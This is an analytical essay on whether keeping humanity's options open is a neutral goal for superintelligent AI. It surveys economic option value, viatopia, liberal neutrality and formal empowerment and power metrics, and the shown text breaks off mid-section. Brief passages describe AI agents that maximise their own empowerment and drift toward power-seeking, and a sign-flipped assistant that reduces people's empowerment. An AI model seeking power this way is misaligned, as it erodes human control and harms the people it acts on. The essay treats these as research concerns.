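# Is option preservation a value-neutral goal for advanced AI?

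## What option preservation proposes and what neutrality would mean

Option preservation is a proposed goal for very capable AI systems. A system with this goal would keep a wide range of futures and choices open to people instead of bringing about one future its designers had picked. An option is something a person or group could bring about if they chose to, and a person's opportunity set, or menu, is all the options open to them at a given time. A closure is the permanent loss of an option. Human extinction would close every option, and a government that nobody could ever remove would close many.

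The proposal matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. Whoever builds such a system must give it some goal, and almost any description of a good world takes a side in disputes people have never settled, such as those over religion, equality, family, the worth of animals, and the use of wealth. Option preservation appears to take no side. People with very different values might all accept it, each hoping to use the open future in their own way. Whether it is neutral depends on what "neutral" means and on choices that the phrase "keep options open" doesn't specify.

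### Why it looks attractive

Nobody can be sure which values are right. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) advises people to act as though they have almost no idea what the best achievable futures would look like, because they still have so much to learn about morality and the facts. He thinks past visions of utopia support this advice, because many of them look horrible now.

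People also disagree, and would continue to disagree even if one of them were right. A superintelligence could make its choices permanent. MacAskill uses the term "value lock-in" for an event after which one value system, or one set of them, persists for an extremely long time. His examples, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, include a world government and a dominant AI that executes a fixed set of rules. The first settlers of space might also lock in values by fixing who may use other worlds.

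These considerations support slightly different conclusions. Ignorance is a reason to keep options open only for people who expect to learn, and it gives no reason to those who are already certain. Disagreement is a reason to keep the future open as a compromise, which could make sense even among people who are all certain and will never change their minds. Permanence makes it worse to get either matter wrong.

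### Option value in economics

Economists studied a smaller version of this problem decades earlier, about preserving parks and forests rather than futures. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that society may do well to subsidise some private businesses that cannot cover their costs. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, retell his example of a privately owned park with giant sequoias. Suppose the owner charges every visitor the most that visitor would pay and still loses money. By ordinary reasoning, the owner should close the park. But people who might visit one day also benefit from having the chance to, and the owner has no way to charge them for it. Weisbrod counted what they would pay for that chance, including people who never end up visiting.

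Reiling and Anderson define option value as what someone who does not currently use a good would pay to keep the chance of buying it later at the going price. They think it is significant only when the person is unsure of ever wanting the good, the good cannot be stored, it has no substitute, and restarting production would be extremely expensive.

Economists then disagreed about whether option value was a separate quantity. Long held that it was just consumer's surplus (the gap between what buyers would pay and what they do pay) under a new name, while Lindsay compared it to an insurance premium. Reiling and Anderson raise another difficulty that applies directly to AI. A valley that people might want to visit has option value, but so may the output of a dam that would destroy it. Development opens some options and closes others, so the advice to keep options open is not enough to decide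 whether to build.

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, made a different argument for caution that does not depend on people disliking risk. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with the owner of a forest, who can clear it permanently for farming or leave it standing and still be able to clear it next year. The owner knows what the crops will earn but not what the forest is worth, because it may hold valuable genetic information. If the owner waits, keeping the forest gives a total of 320 if it turns out valuable and 60 if it turns out ordinary, while clearing it after waiting gives 140 in either case. An owner who waits will therefore keep the forest if it turns out valuable and clear it otherwise.

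Now let both kinds of news be equally likely, and let clearing at once be worth 200. Waiting is worth half of 320 plus half of 140, which is 230. A promise to keep the forest for ever is worth half of 320 plus half of 60, which is 190. Someone who compares only the two permanent commitments will clear the forest, 200 against 190. Someone who notices that waiting is possible will wait. Quasi-option value is the gain from waiting over the better of the two commitments:

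quasi-option value = E(wait) − max[E(clear now), E(keep for ever)] = 230 − 200 = 30

where E stands for expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

The argument for delay needs uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and learning during the delay. The OECD says that delay gains nothing where nothing can resolve the ignorance. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that the argument also assumes the information arrives with time whether or not the owner clears the land. Where people can find out only by trying, waiting teaches them nothing and the case for it weakens. This is a real concern with values, because people may learn what a way of life is worth mainly by living it.

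The forest example also assumes a way of scoring outcomes. Somebody decided that the valuable forest was worth 320 and the ordinary one 60, and the owner uses quasi-option value only to decide how to act on those scores. In practice, the scores can matter more than the benefit of waiting. The OECD cites work on tropical forest in Costa Rica in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

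Economists moved closer to the AI case when they allowed for uncertainty about what people will want, as well as about facts. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives the value of keeping an asset from maximising welfare over time when future preferences are unknown. This is still a theory of the good, though a thin one, because it assumes that what counts is future people getting what they want, while leaving open what that will be.

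### The long reflection and viatopia

Philosophers applied similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. MacAskill discussed a "long reflection" in a January 2018 interview, which is listed in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection*. Toby Ord gave the idea a central place in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security?* describes the three phases of his strategy. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which it has preserved and protected its long-term potential, then undertakes the long reflection, and finally achieves its potential. In a passage quoted at the start of *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord describes the long reflection as a time to "reflect upon what we truly desire" and to compare visions of the future before choosing among them.

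In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that humanity could reach a long reflection, sustain it, or use it to find the best future. The economist Robin Hanson called it a "crazy bad idea" in the title of a 2021 post. Another objection concerns the order of the phases. According to the EA Forum entry, reducing existential risk and retaining moral option value (the value of being able to act on later moral insight) trade off against each other throughout. For example, a world authority with the power to inspect every laboratory might prevent an engineered plague, but it would also close off many political arrangements that people might have preferred.

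MacAskill's more recent term is viatopia, which he explains as "by way of this place". In *Better Futures* he described it as a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral points of view can flourish, many futures remain open, and people make major decisions through reflective processes. *Viatopia*, his January 2026 essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, defines it as a halfway state from which society is heading towards a future close to the best possible, even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to a teenager getting a good education before settling on a career, and to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a direction.

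He contrasts the idea with utopianism, which aims for an ideal end-state, and with protopianism, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time without a larger picture. He treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia.

The essay has two lists. One is of "societal primary goods", on the model of John Rawls's primary goods, the things that rational people want whatever else they want:

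- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other contests that destroy value
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

The other is of conditions that help a society steer:

- optionality, so that a wide variety of futures remain possible
- people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values
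- collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time
- decision-making processes that help people realise what they value as fully as possible
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures

MacAskill calls the list provisional. Optionality is one of its ten entries, and some of the others conflict with it. Stability is the clearest example, since some people will want to overturn a stable structure and be unable to. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill answered that society can lock in a deliberative process and leave the outcome open, roughly as the American Constitutional Convention did. That is reasonable, but people can object to a deliberative process too. The writer Wei Dai replied to the viatopia proposal that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most lack the capacity or the philosophical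 tradition to reflect on their values well. If he is right, letting the better arguments win requires a judge, and people will dispute the choice of judge as much as they dispute the values.

### Whole target, constraint or interim policy

People who recommend keeping options open have different jobs in mind for the goal, and an objection to one version often misses another.

Option preservation could be an AI system's only goal, in which case the system would settle every trade-off by a score for people's options. Researchers have written several mathematical objectives of roughly this kind. Such a system's decisions would depend heavily on how its designers define the score, and it might have reason to stop people from ever making commitments, because a commitment uses up options.

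Option preservation could instead be one constraint among others. The system would cure diseases or run factories, subject to a rule against closing off too many options. Viatopia is close to this, as is Charbel Raphael's proposal that every organisation building superintelligence sign up to a set of principles, including preserving optionality (with no irreversible lock-in), distributing power and maintaining reversibility. The system's other goals bring in values of their own, so a neutral constraint would not make the system neutral.

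Option preservation could also be an interim policy, in force until people have decided what they want. The long reflection is a policy of this kind. So are some of the measures that MacAskill groups under keeping options open in *Better Futures*, which include making explicitly temporary commitments, slowing the period in which AI speeds up its own development, and preventing autocracy after the arrival of general-purpose AI. These are mostly tasks for governments and laboratories, and an AI system would take them on only if its designers gave it the goal. An interim policy has the same rationale and conditions as the forest owner's decision to wait, because it is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. It also needs an end, so somebody has to judge when people have decided and whose decisions count.

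### Two senses of neutrality

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state can be neutral between conceptions of the good, meaning people's views of what makes a life worth living. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) distinguishes several possible meanings of "neutrality", two of which matter most for option preservation.

Neutrality of justification concerns the reasons for a policy. In Patten's version, a state violates it when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception of the good. Option preservation needs a somewhat stricter version, in which its defenders cannot rely on any contested view of what is good, because they claim that people with very different values could accept the goal. A premise such as "choosing for oneself matters more than obeying God" would undermine that claim.

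A policy has neutrality of effect when it does not make some ways of life or value systems fare better than others. Patten adds that measuring this requires a baseline, and that a way of life can fare better by gaining followers or by becoming easier to live.

One of his examples shows how the two come apart. A local authority owns a field and has banned team sports on it. It now lets any group sign up to play any team sport there. The reason could simply be that residents want somewhere to play, and nobody on the council needs an opinion on whether softball is a better game than cricket. But the town has a great many softball players and only a handful of cricketers. Softball thrives. The cricketers have exactly the same right to the field and still cannot raise enough players for a match. The policy has neutrality of justification and lacks neutrality of effect. (Patten uses the case to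 defend another standard, neutrality of treatment, which asks the state to give rival conceptions equal help or hindrance whatever comes of it. The council passes that one.)

Neither sense of neutrality works as the only test. Neutrality of justification is too easy to satisfy. Patten imagines legislators who establish the majority's church because it will make the state more effective, with no view on whether its teachings are true. Their reason is neutral, but the policy favours one religion. An AI could likewise protect one group's power for the sake of safety. Neutrality of effect is too hard to satisfy. Patten notes that boring and unpopular ways of living fare worse even under basic liberties than under a regime that keeps people in their place. If freedom of speech and religion fail this test, option preservation surely will too. The useful questions are then who loses, by how much,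 and whether they have a fair complaint.

Patten himself thinks the state should be neutral in many matters because people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold, and he accepts that this reason is not neutral. Charles Larmore reads John Stuart Mill similarly, according to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*. On his reading, Mill's principles are neutral between ways of life, but his argument for them rests on the value of individuality, which many people reject. An AI that kept options open might likewise be even-handed in its daily conduct even if the case for building it that way was not neutral.

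A still weaker claim is that option preservation is less partisan than the alternatives, which could be true even if it is neutral in neither sense. MacAskill makes a comparative argument of this kind in *What We Owe the Future* (passage from *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). If lock-in is coming either way, he writes, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" over narrow and unreflective ones. He states this as a preference and does not present it as neutral. The strength of the comparative claim depends on the alternative. Option preservation is clearly less partisan than a superintelligence that carries out one ruler's vision, but it is much less obvious that it is less partisan than a system that does what a majority votes for, or one that helps each user with whatever the user asks.

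### Six settings

Whatever role option preservation plays, designers must choose six settings before a system can act on it. For each choice, we can ask whether the reasons for it rest on a contested view of the good, and which ways of life it would help or harm.

- Holders: the designers must say which beings are option holders, whose options the system preserves, and so whether children, future people, animals or AI systems count.
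- Options: they must choose a grain, the fineness of description that decides when two things are one option or two.
- Weights: they must say how much one option matters relative to another, or else treat a new brand of soap as equal to a new career.
- Exclusions: they must say which options the system may close, or must close, such as one person's option of killing millions.
- Aggregation: they must choose a formula that turns many people's options into one score, and with it how much one person may lose so that others can gain.
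- Time: they must decide how far ahead the system looks, and by what discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, it multiplies value that arrives one period later.

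## Formulas that tell an AI to keep people's options open

AI researchers have written several formulas for keeping people's options open, and they had to choose the settings in each one to calculate a value. Some began as ways to stop robots from breaking things. Others began as measures of how much control an animal or a machine has over its surroundings, and researchers later applied them to people.

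### Penalties for what a robot closes off

A robot whose only task is to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. Designers cannot list everything that matters, so *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a general penalty. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and its reachability is how easily the robot could bring it about from the current state. In the simplest version, reachability is the robot's highest achievable probability of ever reaching the state. Another version multiplies by a discount factor for every step, so with a factor of 0.9, a state the robot can certainly reach in three steps has a reachability of 0.9³, or 0.73. The robot loses points for every state that is less reachable than it would have been if the robot had done nothing.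 Nobody can put a broken vase back together, so breaking it reduces the reachability of every state with an intact vase to zero.

Only the discounted version penalizes delay. Without discounting, a robot could put a state out of reach for a thousand years and lose no points, as long as it could eventually get there. Krakovna and colleagues also define a graded version, which gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. Designers then have to choose a measure of similarity, which means deciding whether a good replica makes up for the vase.

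In 2020, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, a method that uses goals instead of states. Designers give the robot a set of extra goals unrelated to its task. The penalty for an action grows with how much it changes the robot's ability to pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty discourages gathering power as well as breaking things.

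Both penalties constrain a robot that has some other job. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that both also measure what the robot could still do, not what people could do. Often this makes no difference, since a smashed vase is lost to everyone. But if a robot locks the front door with a family inside and keeps the key, the family cannot get out, even though the robot has lost no options.

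### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how strongly an agent's actions can influence what happens next. (An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program.) They borrowed channel capacity from the theory of communication, where it is the most information that a line can carry. Here the agent's actions are the message, and the state of the world some steps later is what arrives at the other end:

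empowerment = max MI(actions; later state)

MI stands for mutual information, or how much an observer could learn about the actions from seeing only the later state. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. Someone facing four buttons that open four different doors has 2 bits of empowerment, because the open door reveals which button they pressed. If all four buttons open the same door, they have 0 bits. The formula doesn't include the person's goals, so someone who dislikes all four rooms behind the doors still has 2 bits. The same researchers called a later paper *Keep Your Options Open*.

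In its original form, empowerment measures an agent's own influence. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment in larger environments than most earlier work had used, and looked for behaviour that theory predicts, such as gathering resources, altering the surroundings and surviving. In the survival game Crafter, the agents built a house. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates the empowerment of AI agents built on language models and treats it as a proxy for how capable they are. A powerful system that aimed to maximise its own empowerment would be close to what people in AI safety fear most. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) warns that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeker.

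Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that robots should work to empower people, as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The formula for empowerment can describe either a helpful assistant or a power-seeking one, depending on whose actions go into it, and the mathematics does not determine whose actions those should be.

### Assistants trained to empower one person

The exact measure takes a great deal of computing. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used a substitute that takes less: how widely the final states scatter if the person acts at random for a while. An assistant that increases the scatter will open closed doors without knowing which one the person wants to go through. They believe they were the first to use the idea successfully with real people. As one would expect, their assistant could not outperform one that already knew the person's goal.

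Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, objected that random behaviour is a poor guide to what people want to do, and that the method fails in complicated settings. They proposed effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and later states given how the person actually behaves, added up over time with a discount factor. This is easier to estimate because the program needs only samples of real behaviour, but an option the person never uses adds nothing to the score. If someone never visits the library, an assistant could let it close without lowering that person's effective empowerment. Weisbrod argued in the case of the sequoias that people who never go may still value the chance.

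Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on how well people do at their own goals. Its square root cannot exceed β/e times the average reward the person achieves, where β measures how dependably the person picks the better action and e is about 2.72. The proof assumes a long time horizon, that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, and that a person with unlimited time could reach any state. If that last assumption holds wherever the person is, no option can be permanently closed, and preventing such closures is the whole purpose of option preservation. The theorem therefore supports using empowerment for everyday help much more than it supports using it to guard the long-term future.

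They tested the method on two games. In a grid of squares, a simulated person tried to reach a goal while the assistant moved blocks one step at a time. With two blocks it ended up level with AvE, though it learned more slowly. On harder versions, with up to ten blocks, it did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The other game was Overcooked, in which two players prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. Here the simulated person was a program that had learned to copy human players. The scores were:

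| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Guessing the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen the assistant learned to wait until the person had put an onion in a pot and then add another, even though a second pot was nearly full. That looks like following someone's lead. No real people took part, however, and the simulated cook always wanted to cook. The experiment shows that an assistant can help with a goal it does not know, and leaves open how it would treat people who want incompatible things. (Helping one user can also shrink a bystander's influence, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows.)

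Myers and colleagues acknowledge some of the dangers. They write that it would be trivial to reverse the sign so that the assistant minimises someone's empowerment, and they imagine people using such a tool against political opponents. They also observe that a family with a new baby can go to far fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised empowerment might count this as a loss, and they do not want assistants to stand in the way of people having children.

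Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. A common complaint about these assistants is that their suggestions start out helpful but run too long and build in a wrong guess, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues observe that when the next stretch of code is predictable, the programmer's choice of it carries little information, and so little empowerment. They propose that the assistant write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

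They trained the assistant on 4,138 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, each with one solution written by a language model. They cut each solution at a random point and taught the assistant to continue it for as long as a language model gave the whole continuation a probability above a threshold. The link to empowerment is loose because the predictability of the text is only an upper bound on the programmer's influence, they estimate it from a single sample, and their version covers only the next action.

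They first tested it with another language model as the programmer, which accepted or rejected suggestions and added short pieces of code. On 554 contest problems, with Google's Gemma-3-27B as the programmer, a small Llama model trained this way led to a correct program 17.6% of the time, against 7.0% for the best alternative. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, one assistant led to a correct program 28.2% of the time, against 17.0% for the best alternative. Another reached 21.8% against 19.8%, a gap no bigger than the margin of error. In the abstract, they claim an average improvement of 192% over a baseline that imitates the programmer. Their tables show improvements of about 31% to 191% over the version that imitates the next 20 tokens (word fragments). The average of the six comparisons is about 107%, which is still a large effect, though on a narrow kind of task.

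Then they tested it on 18 people. Each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem with no assistant, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was the empowerment assistant and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy the empowerment assistant more in practice (p = 0.015). It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and participants accepted a larger share of them (8.08%, compared with 6.18%). They also deleted less of what they had accepted (9.56 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.91). More participants (61%) thought its suggestions were more relevant, but with so few people that could easily be chance.

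Programmers liked an assistant that interrupted them less and wrote shorter pieces of code. This is good evidence about coding assistants but rather weak evidence about keeping options open. The researchers gave each participant one of two set puzzles at random, so the study could not show how well the assistant serves people who choose their own goals. The designers also had to decide what counts as predictable. In the simulations, the assistant stopped once the probability of its suggestion fell below about 80%. In the study with people, the threshold was about 6%, because participants in a pilot tended to prefer that setting. The probabilities come from a language model that has learned from the code most people write, so a programmer with an unusual approach would get suggestions that lead back to the usual one.

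### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham think that channel capacity is an incomplete measure of power, because power is the ability to attain goals and the formula leaves goals out. Their alternative has several layers. The first scores one person's ability to attain one goal, and the second combines these scores into a measure of that person's power. The upper layers combine the results across people, times and uncertain outcomes.

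A goal, in their sense, is a set of states. The goal of living by the sea is the set of all states in which the person lives by the sea. Each person has a set of possible goals, which need not include anything they currently want. Their goal-attainment capability C for one goal is:

C = 1, if the goal already holds

C = γ × (expected C at the next step), if it does not

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and C is 0 if events have ended with the goal unmet. The expectation depends on how the system believes this person would act if they had this goal, how other people are likely to act, and what the system itself does. C is therefore the probability that the person attains the goal, reduced for delay. Heitzig and Potham describe it as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. They list six conditions that any such measure should meet, including that C is zero exactly when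 the person has no chance of attaining the goal. More than one formula meets these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

Individual power I combines the capabilities:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over every goal in the set, and ζ (the Greek letter zeta) is a number above 1. The formula follows from seven conditions, which do different work:

- Only the capabilities matter, and it makes no difference which goal each belongs to. More capability always means more power, and goals on which two situations agree cannot affect which one ranks higher. Together with the rule that unattainable goals add nothing, this makes I depend on a sum with one term per goal.
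- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This makes the terms grow faster than the capabilities do, so one sure thing beats two even chances.
- Delaying everything equally never changes which of two situations gives more power. Only powers, logarithms and a few relatives behave like this, and the others break down when a capability is zero, which leaves C^ζ.
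- If a person's life consists of two unconnected parts, their power is the sum of the power in each. Someone with four options in one part and two in the other has eight combinations, and the logarithm turns 4 × 2 = 8 into 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

The result is power in bits, which the authors describe as a function of the effective number of goals a person can attain.

### What "goal-agnostic" covers

Heitzig and Potham call their approach goal-agnostic, meaning that the system neither knows nor forms beliefs about what anyone wants. They contrast it with assistance games, in which a robot starts out uncertain about a person's goals and learns them from the person's behaviour. They argue against learning goals on the grounds that goals change and observers cannot reliably work them out. A goal-agnostic system would avoid one kind of partisanship, since it would not favour people whose plans it approved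 of.

But somebody has to supply the set of possible goals. The authors require only that every state belong to at least one goal, which they call a very weak form of goal-agnosticism. A set containing only the goal "anything at all happens" would meet this requirement, and under it everyone would have 0 bits of power whatever happened to them. The authors suggest deriving a better set from what language models have learned about human goals in general. This would avoid inferring people's personal aims, though the set would presumably reflect the goals that people write about most. In an appendix they concede that designers could distort or manipulate the set, for instance by listing many more variations of one kind of goal than of another.

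The model of human behaviour matters too. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), identifies people's habits, social norms and expectations of each other as the only significantly "semantically loaded" parts of the system's picture of the world. For example, a woman in a strict religious community might have the goal of becoming an engineer somewhere else. If the system believes that she would defy the community's norms to pursue it, it counts her as having the option. If it believes that she would follow them anyway, it counts her as hardly having it, and may treat the community as an obstacle to her power. Many members would see that as hostile to their way of life, while many people who have left would say the system was right.

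Goals about how an outcome is reached are harder to include in these formulas. Someone may want to climb a mountain without help, but the system can distinguish this from being flown to the top only if its description of the state includes how the person got there.

The authors do not claim that the whole objective is free of value judgements. They list six parameters that they call normative:

- the discount factor γ for people's goals, where lower values favour goals people can attain soon
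- ζ, where higher values favour goals people can attain reliably
- ξ, where higher values protect the least powerful people more
- the system's own discount factor, where lower values favour power in the near term
- η, where higher values favour a steady level of power over time
- ρ, where higher values give the system more reason to reduce uncertainty

A seventh number sets how hard the system maximises. The authors leave it out of their list, but they say designers must choose it by trading off two kinds of risk, which seems just as much a judgement. So "goal-agnostic" describes what the system knows about each person, and they do not use it to claim that the objective is neutral.

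### How much reliability is worth

The parameter ζ looks technical, and it is a good test of whether a technical choice can stay clear of values. Suppose that each outcome in a simple situation is a separate goal, and ignore the discount for delay. Then the formulas give these scores in bits:

| Situation | Channel capacity | I with ζ = 1 | I with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of four certain outcomes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
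| Choice of two certain outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice of two coin tosses, four different results | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choice of three coin tosses, six different results | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| No choice, one of four outcomes at random | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In the third row, a person who wants any particular one of the four results can pick the right coin and get it half the time. With ζ = 1 the sum is 4 × ½ = 2, and log₂ 2 is 1 bit. With ζ = 2 it is 4 × ¼ = 1, which is 0 bits. (If the set of goals also covers the present state, every sum rises by 1. The numbers change but the ranking does not.)

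Suppose a settled town offers people two secure trades, while a frontier offers three risky ventures, each with two equally likely endings. The town gives people more power when ζ is above log₂ 3 (about 1.58), and the frontier does when ζ is below it. At ζ = 2, for example, the town gives 1 bit and the frontier 0.58. Heitzig and Potham's conditions allow any ζ above 1, so they are compatible with both rankings. If a system could open only one of the two places to people, its choice would depend on the value of ζ its designers had picked.

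They want ζ above 1 because it gives the system an incentive to reduce uncertainty, and because they think a person who can choose between two certain outcomes is more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses. Many people would agree, such as those who buy insurance, but pioneers, gamblers and some artists might not. Setting ζ above 1 therefore involves a mild value judgment about what makes options worth having.

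They give different reasons for setting ζ to exactly 2. With that value, the person in the last row of the table, who has no influence while chance decides everything, scores −2, and the person in the first row, who decides everything, scores 2 bits. They find this symmetry natural, and they like that the resulting formula is simple and closely related to a known quantity in information theory. The symmetry is a weak reason, because it appears only when the set of goals leaves out the present state. If the set covers every state, as they require elsewhere, power can never fall below zero.

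Choosing a formula for its mathematical elegance at least satisfies neutrality of justification, since elegance involves no opinion about how anyone should live. Legislators who establish the majority's church to make the state more effective also have a neutral reason, but their law still favors one religion. Similarly, the formula still ranks the town above the frontier.

The discount factor γ raises the same difficulty. Heitzig and Potham keep it below 1 because goals can become irrelevant over time. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, a goal that a person will certainly attain in ten steps has a capability of 0.35 and adds 0.12 to the sum. Eight such goals together add slightly less than one goal the person has already attained. People who plant forests or save for their grandchildren would want a higher γ. The designers also have to decide how long a step lasts, which could be a day or a decade.

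One option would be to let each person set their own ζ and γ. The system would then have to learn something about what each person values, which the approach was meant to avoid. People would also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. A higher ζ lowers a person's score in the same circumstances, so a system that gives priority to the least powerful would give more help to whoever claimed to care most about certainty.

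## Counting options and telling them apart

When a person can be sure of attaining any one of k goals, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives log₂ k bits, which amounts to counting the goals. Economists had already derived the same rule. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) ranked sets of options by the freedom they offer, using no information about the chooser's preferences. They proved that the only ranking that satisfies three plausible conditions is the one in which a set with more options offers more freedom.

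### Why the axioms lead to counting

The conditions, or axioms, are these:

- No-choice indifference: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only take the train is exactly as free as someone who can only take the bus.
- Strict monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, never changes how they rank against each other.

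Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives a short proof, which goes roughly like this:

1. Menus of the same size tie. The train alone ties with the bus alone, so by independence {train, bicycle} ties with {bus, bicycle}, and the same holds however many more shared options we add. Swapping one option for another therefore never changes how much freedom a menu offers, and enough swaps will turn any menu into any other of the same size.
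2. One more option always means more freedom. {train, bus} beats {train}. If we add the same further options to both, the first menu still wins.
3. Larger menus therefore beat smaller ones in general. To compare five options with three unrelated ones, drop two of the five. The three that remain offer less than the five did (step 2) and exactly as much as the unrelated three (step 1), so the five win.

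Pattanaik and Xu did not assume that every pair of menus is comparable; that also follows from their axioms. Each axiom looks harmless on its own, but together they imply a lot, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up at least one of them.

Foster tested which axiom matters most by weakening the others. He first replaced strict monotonicity with the milder condition that an extra option never reduces freedom. This left only two rankings: counting, and a useless one in which all menus tie. He then weakened independence as well, so that adding an option to both menus could turn a win into a tie. He thinks this is reasonable because two very different menus may tie once both gain an option far better than anything already on either. The only new rankings this allowed count options up to some cap and ignore any beyond it. He concluded that no-choice indifference is the key axiom.

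Critics object that this axiom ignores what the option is. In Foster's example, a graduate named Jill would like to be a civil engineer. Under no-choice indifference, a society where she can only be an engineer gives her exactly as much freedom as one where she can only be a teacher, or only a servant. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, regards the axiom as beyond serious doubt, since two people who both have no choice are equally unfree. I think both can be right, because the axiom is believable as a claim about how much choice someone has but much less believable as a claim about what an AI system should protect. Option preservation needs the second claim.

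### A train and two buses

The best-known counterexample to counting targets independence. Suppose someone can leave a village by train, blue bus or red bus. The train alone ties with the blue bus alone, so by independence, adding the red bus to both menus means that {train, red bus} ties with {blue bus, red bus}. Yet almost everybody would say that the first menu offers more freedom. Independence does not allow for the fact that a red bus adds something to a menu with only a train but next to nothing to one that already has a blue bus.

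Pattanaik and Xu raised this problem themselves, using cars instead of buses. In their 1990 summary, they called counting a "naive principle". Cote reports that they later rejected the monotonicity and independence conditions because they found the result absurd.

One can also keep all three axioms and deny that the two buses are two options. That leaves the difficulty of saying when two things are one option, which philosophers call the problem of individuation. For an AI system, this is the choice of grain, or how finely to distinguish options, and it can matter far more than any real change in what people can do. The table applies Heitzig and Potham's formula to a village that people can leave by train, ferry or bus. As in the earlier examples, it ignores the discount for delay, leaves the present state out of the goals and sets ζ at 2.

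| Ways to leave | Goals in the model | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Train, ferry, bus | 3 | 1.585 |
| Train, ferry, bus in a choice of 1,000 colours | 1,002 | 9.969 |
| Bus in a choice of 1,000 colours | 1,000 | 9.966 |
| Bus in a choice of 1,003 colours | 1,003 | 9.970 |
| Train, ferry, bus in one of 1,000 colours at random | 1,002 | 1.001 |

With the coarse description, closing the railway and the ferry removes 1.585 bits, which is all the person had. With the fine description, the same closures remove about 0.003 bits, so a system could close both, paint three more buses and record a gain.

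The last row shows the opposite error. If passengers can't choose the colour, each colour of bus is a separate goal that they attain one time in a thousand. With ζ = 2, each goal adds only a millionth to the sum, so the bus service adds 0.001 where it used to add 1. The measured loss from closing it would be less than 0.001 bits, although it takes people to the same places as before. A finer description therefore makes an option count for more if people control the extra detail, and for almost nothing if the detail is random.

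A model can distort the ranking of menus by describing some parts of life in more detail than others, which any realistic model will do. If the model instead gave the train, the ferry and the bus 1,000 selectable colours each, every menu would gain the same 9.97 bits and the ranking would not change.

Heitzig and Potham have a partial defence. They assume that people make more mistakes when they have more options, so their system would not offer a thousand buses. In their model the ideal number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how dependably the person picks what they want. For someone with e^β = 100 and ζ = 2, that is 99 options, and the person would get the one they wanted about half the time. But this only limits the number of options, much like the caps in Foster's result, and 99 buses still score the same as 99 careers.

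### What counting assumes about people

Counting options is appealing because it seems to involve no opinion about what people want, but it can also be read as a special case of a measure that Foster attributes to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow's measure averages how well a given menu could satisfy each of the preferences a person might turn out to have. If every possible order of preference is equally likely, no option is special, so the average depends only on the number of options and the measure can reduce to counting.

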